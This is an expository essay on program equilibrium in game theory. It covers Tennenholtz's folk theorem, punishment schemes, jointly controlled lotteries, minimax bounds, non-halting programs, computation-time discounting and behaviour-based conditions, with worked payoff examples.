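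### An unequal agreement

If both players submit this program, Row gets 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 and Column gets 3 − 3/4 = 2.25. Row does worse than under mutual cooperation and Column does better.

Column's program, like the clique program, defects against any other text. If Row switches to a program that defects, Row therefore gets at most 1, not the 2.5 it would get if Column went on cooperating three times out of four. Any switch loses Row at least 0.5. Column also gets at most 1 after switching and loses at least 1.25. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

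The agreement can be even more unequal. If Column cooperates with probability q, Row gets 2q and Column gets 3 − q. At q = 1/2, Row gets 1 and Column gets 2.5, so Column takes the whole gain from cooperation. This is still an equilibrium, because Row would also get 1 by submitting always-defect. At q = 0.49, Row would get 0.98 and would switch to always-defect.

### Why no single player gains

The general proof follows the same steps. Let σ be an individually rational profile, let p be the program that contains it, and suppose that everyone submits p. All the comparisons succeed, every copy reaches the default line, and player i's copy plays σ_i. Each player i therefore has expected payoff u_i(σ).

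Now let player i alone submit some other program. Every other player's copy goes through the tests in order. It finds a match each time until it reaches the test for player i, where it finds a mismatch, plays its entry in row i and stops. Player i therefore faces the combination of mixed strategies that the author chose to hold i to v_i. The new program may be very sophisticated, but in the end it produces some distribution over player i's actions, and none of these distributions earns more than v_i against that combination. So

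payoff after deviating ≤ v_i ≤ u_i(σ),

and player i doesn't gain. Submitting something that isn't a valid program doesn't help either, because Tennenholtz assigns a faulty program a payoff lower than any in the base game.

The deviator's program can read the punishments before it acts but can't avoid them. In matching pennies, Column punishes Row by tossing a fair coin. Row's program can read the probabilities (1/2, 1/2) in Column's text but not which side will come up, because the computer makes the draw only when it carries out the DO instruction. If programs couldn't randomise, Column's text would reveal heads or tails and Row's program could match it. Kalai and colleagues face this problem because their commitment devices can't randomise. A player can toss a coin beforehand to pick a device, but the opponent's device can then respond to the one picked.

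### A deviation among three players

With only two players, it is obvious whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a three-player game in which the punishment has to depend on who deviated. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everybody 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect, or transfer 3 from Player 2 to Player 3 or from Player 3 to Player 2. If all three cooperate, each gets 6.

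In the base game players 2 and 3 would both defect, since each gains 5 by doing so. To sustain cooperation, the program uses this table:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1 (player 1 deviates)** | *cooperate* | defect | defect |
| **Row 2 (player 2 deviates)** | take from 2 | *cooperate* | defect |
| **Row 3 (player 3 deviates)** | take from 3 | defect | *cooperate* |

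The diagonal, in italics, is the agreement. Suppose player 2 submits always-defect and the others submit the agreed program.

- Player 1's copy skips the test for player 1. In the test for player 2 it finds a mismatch, looks up row 2, takes 3 from player 2 and stops.
- Player 3's copy compares player 1's text with its own and finds a match. It then finds the mismatch with player 2's text, looks up row 2, defects and stops.

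Player 2 gets 8 from defecting and loses 3 to player 1, for a total of 5 instead of 6. Player 1 gets 0 and player 3 gets 11. Player 2's minimax value is 5, so no other program would have done better.

Both punishments are necessary. If only one of the other players had carried out the punishment, player 2 would have received 8 and would have gained by deviating. Player 1 also has to pick the right target, because taking 3 from player 3 instead would have raised player 2's payoff to 11.

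Comparing texts immediately identifies the player who broke the agreement, because a punisher that uses Tennenholtz's program still has the agreed text even while it defects. Cooper and colleagues designed the game to show how hard it can be to identify that player with programs that work by running one another. Such a program might see player 2 defect without being able to tell whether player 2 had broken the agreement or was punishing player 3 for breaking it.

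### Patience and hidden coins

In a repeated game, a player with a worse deal has to be more patient. Suppose that in each round Row cooperates and Column cooperates with probability q, and that both defect forever after a breach. By defecting, Row gains 1 in the current round and then gets 1 instead of 2q in every later one. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good for Row only if

δ ≥ 1/(2q),

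where δ is the probability of another round. This is 1/2 for full cooperation and 2/3 for the agreement that gives Row 1.5. For the limit case, q = 1/2, it is 1, so no game with any chance of ending can sustain that agreement in this way. The program game has no such condition, because a deviator collects nothing before the punishment.

Repeated games also have a problem with private randomising. If Column is supposed to defect a quarter of the time, Row can't tell from a single defection whether Column is keeping the agreement. Column gains 1 in any round by defecting instead of cooperating, so Column has a reason to defect too often and claim it was chance. The players can avoid this by following a fixed pattern or a public coin toss, which lets everyone see what each player was supposed to do.

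That doesn't help when a punishment has to be unpredictable. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this by adjusting the punishers' later rewards according to the actions they happened to take, so that a punisher has no reason to prefer one required action to another. In the program game, the text of Column's program specifies the probabilities and the computer makes the draw. To defect a third of the time instead of a quarter, Column would have to change the text, and Row's program would detect the change even if Column's program then happened to cooperate.

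### Threats that hurt the punisher

Punishing a defector costs nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin have an example in which punishing is expensive. Its two actions could stand for leaving a neighbour alone (holding) and attacking:

| | Column holds | Column attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Row attacks** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player does better by holding, whatever the other does, and if both hold, both get the best payoff in the table. Attacking is the only way to punish, and the attacker loses more than the victim. An attack limits the victim to a payoff of at most 0, each player's minimax value.

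By Theorem 2, there is a program equilibrium in which each player attacks with probability 1/5. Each player's expected payoff is 0.64 − 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28. Row would like to stop attacking, but if Row submits a program that always holds, Column's program attacks, giving Row 0 and Column −2.

In a repeated game, Column would need a reason to carry out this punishment. Earlier authors had proposed punishing a player who fails to punish, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in this game each further punishment has to be longer than the last, and that if players discount the future at all, eventually no punishment is long enough. In their own solution, both players attack for a fixed number of rounds before returning to the agreement, and the count restarts if either holds back.

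In the program game, Column never has to decide whether to carry out the threat, provided that Column can't override the program's output. Column chose the program's text before knowing what Row would submit, and the computer carries out the action the program outputs. Column also can't safely remove the threat beforehand, because that would change the text and Row's program would attack.

The threat is credible in this sense, but it makes sense for Column to submit the agreed program only if Column is fairly sure that Row will do the same. Suppose Column assigns probability ε to Row submitting a program that always holds, and the remaining probability to Row submitting the agreed one. Column then expects 0.28(1 − ε) − 2ε from the agreed program and ε from always holding, so the agreed program is better only if ε is below about 8.5%.

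A threat can work even when the punishers have the same payoffs as the deviator. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that if threats must be credible and players discount the future, no equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff below 1/4. Manea notes that nobody can give punishers an incentive to punish if their payoffs are identical to the deviator's.

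Programs can sustain much worse outcomes in this game. Suppose the agreed text has players 1 and 3 choose heads and player 2 choose heads only one time in ten. Each player's expected payoff is 0.1. If player 2 submitted a program that always chose heads and the others still chose heads, everyone would get 1. But the other two programs detect the new text and choose opposite sides, so everyone gets 0. The agreement is therefore a program equilibrium, although all three players would prefer that everyone always choose heads.

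### Too many equilibria

Theorem 2 therefore supports many outcomes, good and bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q. The pair (p, q) is individually rational whenever p ≤ 2q and q ≤ 2p, which holds for exactly half of the square of possible pairs. That half includes mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as well as outcomes with payoffs ranging from 1 for Row and 2.5 for Column to 2.5 for Row and 1 for Column.

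*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) treats this as a serious obstacle to cooperation through full transparency, since some of the equilibria are much worse for some or all players than the Nash equilibria of the base game. It proposes showing each program only a number that measures how different the two programs are. Under certain conditions on that measure, the prisoner's dilemma has only one Pareto-optimal equilibrium payoff, and both players cooperate with the same probability, whereas the folk theorem for programs with full access to each other's text does not favour equal treatment.

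*Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) cites experimental evidence that people tend to settle on an equilibrium that is better for everyone, when there is one. This would be a reason to expect the three players above to agree on heads. The tendency doesn't help Row and Column choose between payoffs of 2 each and payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25, because Row prefers the first and Column the second.

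The players have to choose the same terms, because the terms are part of each program's text. Suppose both use Tennenholtz's program, but Row enters full cooperation for both players and Column enters 3/4 for Column. The files differ in one line, so each program treats the other player as a deviator, and both players get a payoff of 1. Any bargaining must take place before the players submit their programs, and the model doesn't describe it.

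DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, point out that earlier work on program games studied the equilibria but not how players might fail to reach one. In their example, two people each use a program to choose one of three meeting times. The first time gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 each. If the programs choose different times, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

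Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that chooses its author's favourite time, but switches if it faces a program that always chooses the other time. The best response to such a program is to always choose one's own favourite, so each person submits a program that does this, and they don't meet. Either program would have been in equilibrium with the one its author expected to face, but both expectations were wrong.

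### Two deviators

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one player at a time, so proofs for repeated games can handle simultaneous deviations in any way. Fudenberg and Maskin ignore them, and Manea picks one of the deviators arbitrarily. Tennenholtz's program stops at the first mismatch, so the remaining players punish the lowest-numbered deviator.

In the three-player game of Cooper and colleagues, this lets players 2 and 3 both gain by deviating together. Suppose player 2 submits always-defect and player 3 submits a program that cooperates half the time. Player 1's copy finds the mismatch with player 2, takes 3 from player 2 for the benefit of player 3, and stops without checking player 3's text. Player 2 then expects 6.5 and player 3 expects 8.5, compared with 6 each under the agreement, while player 1 expects 1.5.

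The equilibrium is therefore not a *strong Nash equilibrium*, Robert Aumann's 1959 term for one in which no group can deviate together in a way that benefits every member. However, player 3 would gain by breaking the pact with player 2. By always defecting, player 3 could get at least 11 whatever player 2's program did in response, and player 2 would then get at most 5. Geffner and Tennenholtz use a weaker requirement that disregards pacts that some member would gain by breaking.

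Whether a pact benefits its members can also depend on the choice of punishment, which Theorem 2 leaves open. Geffner and Tennenholtz describe three pirates who share 300 coins equally unless exactly two of them defect, in which case those two take 150 each. No pirate can gain by defecting alone, but any two can gain by defecting together. A pirate's minimax value is 100, and the other two can hold a pirate to it by both defecting or both cooperating. Tennenholtz's program allows either as the punishment. If the program punishes by cooperating, two pirates who submit always-defect get 150 each and the third gets nothing. If it punishes by defecting, the third pirate also defects and all three get 100.

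## Which payoffs the theorem covers and which it misses

In Tennenholtz's theorem, a payoff profile is feasible only if the players can produce it by randomising independently. He notes in a footnote that he has not considered mixtures of programs, which "may be a subject for further study".

In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, this restriction rules out no payoffs that a joint lottery could produce. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row gets 1 − p + 2q and Column gets 1 − q + 2p. As p and q range from 0 to 1, these pairs fill the four-sided region whose corners are the entries in the payoff table, and no joint lottery over the entries can produce a pair outside it. In some other games, the restriction does rule out pairs that a joint lottery could produce.

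### Fight or relinquish

Kalai and colleagues use this game to show what goes wrong:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both fight and get 2 each, which is also each player's minimax value. If just one player fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. No pair of pure actions gives both players more than 2. They could take turns relinquishing in a repeated game, but in a single round they need a way to choose at random who relinquishes.

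Programs that randomise independently do this badly. If Row fights with probability p and Column with probability q, they get

10p − 8pq and 10q − 8pq.

These are equal only if p = q, and 10p − 8p² is highest at p = 5/8, where each player gets 3.125. Exactly one player then fights with probability 30/64, both fight with probability 25/64, and both relinquish with probability 9/64, in which case nobody gets the prize. A fair joint lottery over "only Row fights" and "only Column fights" would give each player 5.

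Independent randomising also lowers the payoffs available from unequal agreements. If Column is to get at least 2, Row can get at most 4.5 this way (with p = 3/4 and q = 1/2). A joint lottery in which Row fights alone four times out of five also gives Column 2, but gives Row 8.

Reading each other's text doesn't help here, because neither program can see how the other's draw comes out.

### A lottery that neither player can rig

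Kalai and colleagues address this by having the players randomise earlier, when they choose what to submit. Both sides can respond to a random number included in a submission, but a player who supplies the number might not choose it fairly. Both players therefore supply one, a method known as a *jointly controlled lottery*.

Their players submit commitment devices, which are like programs except that a device always selects a definite action. Each device has three parts: a description of the lottery the players have agreed on, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices describe the same lottery, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines the outcome. If the descriptions differ, both players take their fallback actions.

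The equal lottery can have Row fight alone if the result is below 1/2 and Column fight alone otherwise. If Row submits 0.7 and Column submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so Row fights alone.

Suppose Column picks a number uniformly at random and Row tries to cheat by always submitting 0.7. Row then fights alone whenever Column's number is at least 0.3 and less than 0.8, which is still half the time. Another choice by Row would move this interval, wrapping from 1 to 0 if necessary, but not change its length. Row therefore gains nothing by picking a particular number, and neither does Column. Neither player gains by describing a different lottery either, because each player draws the fallback action beforehand from a mixed strategy that holds the other to the minimax value.

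Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. For each such game, a single set of devices is enough to produce, in equilibrium, the payoffs of every individually rational correlated strategy. In fight-or-relinquish, these payoffs fill the triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2).

The proof uses an infinite set of devices. A finite set is enough if all the probabilities in the agreements are multiples of 1/n for some fixed n, and such probabilities would do for most purposes. But Kalai and colleagues also show that, when payoffs are rational numbers, a finite set can produce every payoff exactly only if the feasible and individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

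Kalai and colleagues' devices can't randomise, yet they achieve more than Tennenholtz's programs, which can, because Kalai and colleagues let the players randomise over what they submit, while Tennenholtz has each player submit one definite program. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, applies this randomisation to ordinary programs. Each player writes a random string of zeros and ones into an otherwise agreed program text. Each program checks that the rest of the other's text is as agreed, extracts the string, and combines it with its own to select the outcome. Fortnow notes that randomising over programs would extend Tennenholtz's model in a similar way, though the model's programming language would also need a command for extracting part of a text.

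Another solution is to supply the random numbers from outside. Cooper and colleagues consider programs that all receive the same random sequence, so they could coordinate on a coin flip by each checking whether the first number is below 1/2. The paper uses this shared sequence and programs that run one another to prove a folk theorem with jointly randomised payoffs for any number of players.

### After the draw

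In fight-or-relinquish, the player who loses the lottery relinquishes and gets 0, but would rather have fought and got 2. The loser cannot switch to fighting because they have already submitted a device that relinquishes.

The arrangement differs in this respect from Robert Aumann's older concept of *correlated equilibrium*, in which a mediator draws an outcome and privately tells each player what to do, but the players are free to ignore the advice. A player told to relinquish would always do better by fighting, so the only correlated equilibrium of this game is for both to fight.

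People could run such a lottery with paper contracts. Kalai and colleagues describe a dispute over something indivisible, such as custody of a child, in which each side can insist or yield. If only one side insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. Each side signs a contract and attaches a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first side insists and the second yields. If they differ, the roles are reversed. A side that picks 1 or 2 with equal probability gets 2.5 on average, whatever number the other side picks.

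Public messages could even replace the envelopes. Each party would announce a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and the contract would depend on whether the two counts matched. Under the usual assumption that factoring large numbers is too hard, nobody else could work out a party's count in practice, but the party could later prove it by revealing the factors. The contract would presumably also need a penalty for a loser who refused to reveal their factors.

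### What a constant program guarantees

The other half of Tennenholtz's claim is that no program equilibrium gives a player less than their minimax value, but his proof leaves this open. In the base game, the minimax bound holds because a player could always switch to a best reply. That argument fails in the program game because, if Row switches programs, Column's program can respond to the new text.

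Row can still submit a constant program that plays some mixed strategy σ. Column's program may read the probabilities in σ and choose the response that is worst for Row. By picking the best σ with this in mind, Row can guarantee

max over σ of [ min over s of u_i(σ, s) ],

where s is Column's response. This is Row's *maximin value*. The minimax value has the same ingredients in the opposite order: there the punisher chooses first and Row replies, while here Row chooses first and the punisher replies. Replying is never a disadvantage, so the maximin value can't be higher than the minimax value.

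For two players who can randomise, the two values are equal by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, so no two-player program equilibrium gives either player less than v_i. Von Neumann proved the theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but it applies here because a punisher cares only about lowering Row's payoff. In matching pennies, for example, Row can submit a program that tosses a fair coin and get an expected payoff of 0, Row's minimax value, against any program.

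One of this argument's two assumptions is that the language contains the constant programs. If Row could submit only always-cooperate and Column only always-defect, those programs would be in equilibrium because neither player could submit anything else, and Row would get 0, below the minimax value of 1. Tennenholtz's language contains a constant program for every mixed strategy. Duclaux and colleagues explicitly assume that constant programs are always available, but their programs output a single action rather than probabilities, so their constant programs guarantee less.

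### If the other program can see the coin

The other assumption, which Fortnow's model drops, is that Column's program can read the probabilities in Row's text but not the result of the draw. His model's programs are deterministic, and only the players randomise, by choosing among texts. When a program finds that the opponent has departed from the agreement, it runs the opponent's program to find out its action, then picks the response that is worst for the opponent.

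In matching pennies, Column's program would find out which side Row was about to show, then show the other. Row would always lose, and choosing a program at random wouldn't help, because Column's program reads whichever text Row submits. Row could submit a program that tried to run Column's program, but that program would never finish, which earns the lowest possible payoff in Fortnow's model.

Much worse agreements therefore become stable. Column could win with probability 9/10, leaving Row with an expected payoff of −0.8, and Row would still have no reason to deviate, because deviating would yield −1. Fortnow's theorem requires nonnegative payoffs, but adding 1 to every payoff meets that requirement. He also deducts a little for computing time, so his equilibrium payoffs are only very close to the agreed ones. Fortnow calls the new floor the "pure minimax", but the punishment in his proof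 holds players to the maximin value for pure actions. In matching pennies that value is −1, whereas the minimax value for pure actions is 1.

In Kalai and colleagues' model, players draw their fallback actions beforehand. To protect these actions, Kalai and colleagues exclude from the set of devices any that could respond to the opponent's fallback. They remark that the set could instead include devices that punish any attempt to respond to it.

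### Playing without a device

Kalai and colleagues also secure the minimax value directly, by requiring commitment to be voluntary. For every action in the base game, each player must have a *neutral device* that always takes that action. Each of the opponent's devices must respond the same way to all of the player's neutral devices.

They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. A spouse without a lawyer can be either cooperative or aggressive. The other side's lawyer can see that the spouse has no lawyer, but can't tell whether the spouse will cooperate.

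A constant program meets only the first of the two conditions, because another program can respond differently to the texts of always-cooperate and always-defect. With neutral devices, the argument from the base game applies again. Column's device produces the same distribution over Column's actions whichever neutral device Row picks, so Row can choose the best reply to that distribution and get at least v_i. Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, accordingly describe the result as an exact match between the equilibria and the joint lotteries that give each player at least the minimax value.

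### Guessing a sum

With three players, the maximin and minimax values can differ. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1, and player 3 earns 1 for guessing the sum correctly and 0 otherwise.

If players 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, the sum is 1 half the time, so player 3 guesses 1 and earns 1/2 on average. Players 1 and 2 can lower that average by choosing 1 less often. If each chooses 1 with probability 1/3, the sums 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and player 3 can earn at most 4/9 on average.

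They can't go lower than this by randomising independently. Let a and b be their probabilities of choosing 1, and let P₀, P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of the three sums. Then P₁ = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), and the product of the two terms on the right equals P₀P₂. The square of a sum is at least four times the product of its two terms, so

P₁² ≥ 4P₀P₂.

Let m be the largest of the three probabilities. Since P₀ and P₂ are each at most m and add up to at least 1 − m, their product is at least m(1 − 2m). Therefore m² ≥ 4m(1 − 2m), which gives m ≥ 4/9.

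Players 1 and 2 do better with a joint lottery. If they choose (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with probability 1/3 each, every sum is equally likely and player 3's expected payoff is 1/3. Player 3 can guarantee that much by guessing uniformly at random among the three sums, so 1/3 is player 3's maximin value. The minimax value is 4/9.

*Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a similar example. Players 1 and 2 each show heads or tails, and player 3 names a side and loses 1 if both others show it. To punish player 3, players 1 and 2 can impose an average loss of 1/4 if they choose independently, or 1/2 if they coordinate by both showing the same randomly chosen side.

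Coordination between the other two players hurts player 3 only if player 3 can't predict it. When this game is repeated and everyone remembers everything, player 3's floor stays at −1/4, because player 3 has seen whatever the other two could use to coordinate. If memories are limited, the other two may be able to follow a coordinated pattern too long for player 3 to recognise. Bavly and Peretz show that this advantage becomes negligible if player 3's memory is long enough compared with theirs.

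### The floor depends on the language

In the program game, what players 1 and 2 can do to player 3 depends on what their programs can determine from the texts and what player 3's program can determine from their texts.

Suppose the language lets programs read the probabilities in a constant program. If player 3 always guesses 1, the punishing programs of players 1 and 2 can both choose 0. If player 3 divides the guesses between 0 and 1, both can choose 1, making the sum 2. Player 3's best constant program guesses uniformly and guarantees only 1/3. Players 1 and 2 can coordinate this punishment without a secret signal or randomness because both read player 3's program. If they could also see the result of player 3's draw, as in Fortnow's two-player model, they could avoid every guess and a constant program would guarantee nothing.

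Alternatively, players 1 and 2 could use a jointly controlled lottery, each supplying a number that helps to select the punishment. Kalai and colleagues suggest this for extending their theorem beyond two players, so they measure individual rationality against punishers who can coordinate. But the lottery works only if player 3's device can't respond to the two numbers. A program that could read both other players' programs would add the numbers, work out the punishment and guess the sum correctly every time.

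In Cooper and colleagues' model with shared randomness, every program receives the same random sequence, including the program being punished, so the punishers can't use it to coordinate secretly. The folk theorem for this model therefore allows joint lotteries over outcomes but still uses the minimax value against punishers who randomize independently.

Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, point out that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't rule out program equilibria in which some players get less than their minimax payoff. They don't consider this a serious gap when the players know one another's payoffs, since Kalai and colleagues close it by letting players stay uncommitted. (Peters and Szentes prove a lower bound for their own model of contracts, where a player can also leave every action open.)

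The remark is correct about the proof, but the bound holds in Tennenholtz's own language, provided that each player submits one definite program. A program in that language can only check whether another program's text is the same as its own or some third text. Suppose player 3 submits a text that nobody else has submitted. Every comparison with it fails, whatever player 3's program does, so the programs of players 1 and 2 respond to all such texts with the same probabilities, and they draw independently. Player 3 can therefore submit a constant program that plays the best reply to those probabilities, adding a useless line if somebody else has already submitted that text. This earns at least 4/9 in the guessing game and at least v_i in any game. Cooper and colleagues restate the theorem as an "if and only if", with a proviso about which programs are available.

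The proviso that nobody randomises over programs also matters. Suppose players 1 and 2 each toss a coin to choose between two program texts. Each of their programs can determine which text the other player chose by checking whether it matches its own. Player 3's program can check whether the two texts match, but it cannot determine which text either player chose because it has no way of quoting a text. Players 1 and 2 therefore share a secret, which they can use to hold player 3 to 1/3. So the mixtures that Tennenholtz set aside in his footnote could lower the minimum equilibrium payoff with three players, as well as raise what two players can achieve. The details of the syntax, which he thought unimportant, also help to determine this minimum when there are three or more players.

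## What the model assumes about programs, inspection and commitment

The choice of language also determines whether every program produces an action. Every program in Tennenholtz's loop-free language does, but most programming languages allow loops, which can make a program run forever.

Tennenholtz thought this easy to deal with. In a richer language, he would admit only programs that reach a DO instruction whatever the other players submit. His penalty for faulty programs applies to any that break the rules of the language or don't always settle on one choice. No equilibrium can include a faulty program, because the player who submitted it would gain by switching to any working one. When a player submits a faulty program, all the other players get a payoff far above any in the base game, so nobody can hurt them this way.

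### Programs that never stop

It is hard to enforce a rule that players may only use programs that stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Whether a program stops can also depend on its opponent. For example, a *copying program* runs the other program to find out its action and then takes the same action. It stops against always-cooperate and always-defect but not against a copy of itself, because each copy needs the other's action before it can choose its own.

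Later models handle programs that never stop in different ways. Duclaux and colleagues let players choose only from a set of programs that all stop against one another and against their own copies, which excludes the copying program. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs run forever, and they test for equilibrium using only replacements with which all the programs still stop. Oesterheld also allows a default action, such as defection, if a program never stops.

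The default can determine whether cooperation is stable. Suppose both players submit the copying program in the prisoner's dilemma used so far. If the default is defection, both programs run forever, so both players defect and each gets 1. This isn't an equilibrium, because Row could get 2 by submitting always-cooperate, which Column's program would copy.

If the default is cooperation, each player gets 2. If Row switches to a program that cooperates with probability x, the other player's copying program also cooperates with probability x, so Row gets 1 − x + 2x = 1 + x, which is at most 2. Two copying programs are therefore in equilibrium under this default. A computer can't recognise every program that will run forever, so in practice it could apply a default only by setting a time limit.

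### A charge for running time

Fortnow admits every program and makes computing time costly instead. His players submit arbitrary Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which can carry out any calculation that an ordinary programming language can express. If both programs produce an action and player i's program takes t_i steps, player i receives

δ^(t_i) · u_i(a_1, a_2),

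where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a value of about 1 − 10⁻¹². A program that takes a billion steps then costs its author about a thousandth of the payoff, and one that takes a trillion steps costs 63%.

If neither program produces an action, both players get 0, the lowest possible payoff because the model allows no negative ones. If only one program produces an action, its author gets the best payoff that action could have earned, again discounted for time, and the other player gets 0. Each player's payoff is discounted only for their own program's running time, so nobody can reduce an opponent's payoff by submitting a slow program.

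Fortnow's folk theorem covers any joint lottery over outcomes that gives each player at least the floor described in the previous section. For any margin ε, however small, some δ below 1 allows an exact Nash equilibrium whose payoffs are within ε of the lottery's. The theorem requires that each player be able to get more than the floor somewhere in the game. Fortnow uses this game to show why:

| | Column goes left | Column goes right |
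|---|---|---|
| **Row goes up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players agree that Column will go right and that Row will go up two times out of three. Row gets 1 and Column gets 3. Both players' minimax values are 1, so Tennenholtz's theorem covers this agreement. But Row can get 1 by going up, whatever Column does, and a program that does so immediately loses no payoff to reading Column's text. If Row's program doesn't read that text, Column can safely go left and get more than 3. So no equilibrium of Fortnow's game has payoffs close to 1 and 3.

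Discounting payoffs for computation time does little harm to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the clique program takes t steps to compare the texts, each player gets 2δ^t, while a player who deviates gets at most 1. At Fortnow's value of δ, cooperation remains stable even if the comparison takes 690 billion steps. However, discounting breaks a tie between the clique program and always-defect, which would otherwise each earn 1 against always-defect. The clique program now earns slightly less, so a player who is certain of facing always-defect should submit always-defect too.

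Allowing arbitrary programs also produces equilibria in some games that otherwise have none. In one of Fortnow's examples, two players each name a whole number. The player with the larger number wins 100, and if the numbers are equal, each gets 50. The base game has no Nash equilibrium, since a player can always do better by naming a number so large that the opponent is very unlikely to exceed it. A program in Tennenholtz's language can't prevent this, because its text contains only finitely many numbers and a deviator can name a larger one. Fortnow's program names 1 if the texts match, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and names a number 1 higher than the result. A deviator always gets 0, and two players who submit this program each get almost 50.

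Fortnow also applies the charge to chess, with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. If no fast method of perfect play exists, a program that searched every line of play would leave its author worse off than resigning at once. He suggests, without proof, that equilibrium play would be closer to how people and computers actually play, with a limited search followed by an estimate of who is winning.

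### Hidden draws and rounded probabilities

In Tennenholtz's model, a random draw stays hidden because the computer makes the draw after every other step. Cooper and colleagues instead keep it hidden by making each program deterministic and giving it a private sequence of random numbers as input. If Column's program runs Row's coin-tossing program, it has to supply its own random sequence, so the result is only a sample of what Row's program might do.

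Computers also can't store every probability exactly. Tennenholtz notes that a machine with k binary digits represents probabilities only to within 2⁻ᵏ. He says, without giving details, that his results can be adapted to this limit. In some games, the adapted results can only be approximate.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose the winner gets 1 from the loser. A player can hold the opponent to 0 only by choosing each sign with probability 1/3, which no finite number of binary digits can express. With ten digits, the closest a program can get is 342/1024 for one sign and 341/1024 for each of the others. If the favoured sign is rock, an opponent who always chooses paper gains 1/1024 on average, and any other set of ten-digit probabilities allows at least as large a gain. Since the two payoffs always add up to 0, at least one player gets 0 or less, and that player can gain by submitting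 a new program that exploits the rounding. On such a machine, Tennenholtz's language therefore has no program equilibrium for this game, unless the players randomise over programs. With the best available programs, however, nobody can gain more than about a thousandth by switching.

### Conditions on behaviour

Tennenholtz's conditions refer only to text, so a single extra space can turn cooperation into defection. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, replaced them with conditions on what the players do. (Others do this with programs that run their opponents or prove theorems about them.)

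A strategy in their framework is a tree in which each branch has an action and a condition for taking it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the tree has only two branches, one to cooperate if the condition holds and one to defect otherwise. The condition can refer to either player's action, and in longer games also to past and future actions.

Their method doesn't run the two strategies to find an outcome. It considers every possible outcome and checks which ones agree with both strategies. They call an outcome *coherent* if every action in it satisfies the condition for taking that action. Suppose each player submits "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates":

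- If both cooperate, both conditions hold and both strategies prescribe cooperation, so the outcome is coherent.
- If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row's condition fails and Row should have defected, so the outcome isn't coherent. The reverse case fails in the same way.
- If both defect, both conditions fail and both strategies prescribe defection, so this outcome is coherent too.

This pair of strategies therefore has two coherent outcomes, but other pairs can have any number from none to four. If Row's strategy is "cooperate if and only if Row defects", no outcome is coherent, whatever Column submits. If each player's strategy is "cooperate if and only if I cooperate", all four are. If Row's strategy is "cooperate if and only if we both cooperate" and Column's is "defect if and only if we both defect", every outcome is coherent except the one where Row cooperates and Column defects.

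When strategies set conditions on behaviour, their exact wording doesn't matter. Column could write "cooperate unless Row fails to cooperate" and the coherent outcomes would be the same. But a pair of strategies with two coherent outcomes doesn't have definite payoffs, so we can't yet tell whether a player would gain by switching. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that coherence doesn't involve the players' preferences and comes before any question of equilibrium. Defining a program equilibrium this way would also require a rule for selecting an outcome when there are several coherent ones or none.

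Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns a logical formula into a set of strategies. Each variable becomes a player who can choose true or false, and one further player's conditions are consistent only if those choices make the formula true.

They also note that exactly one outcome is coherent when no decision depends, directly or through other decisions, on itself. One can then work out the decisions in order, starting with those that depend on nothing. But under this condition, at least one player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma must act unconditionally. If that player cooperates, the other does best to defect, so mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium. The clique program avoids this problem because its condition refers to a text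 instead of an action.

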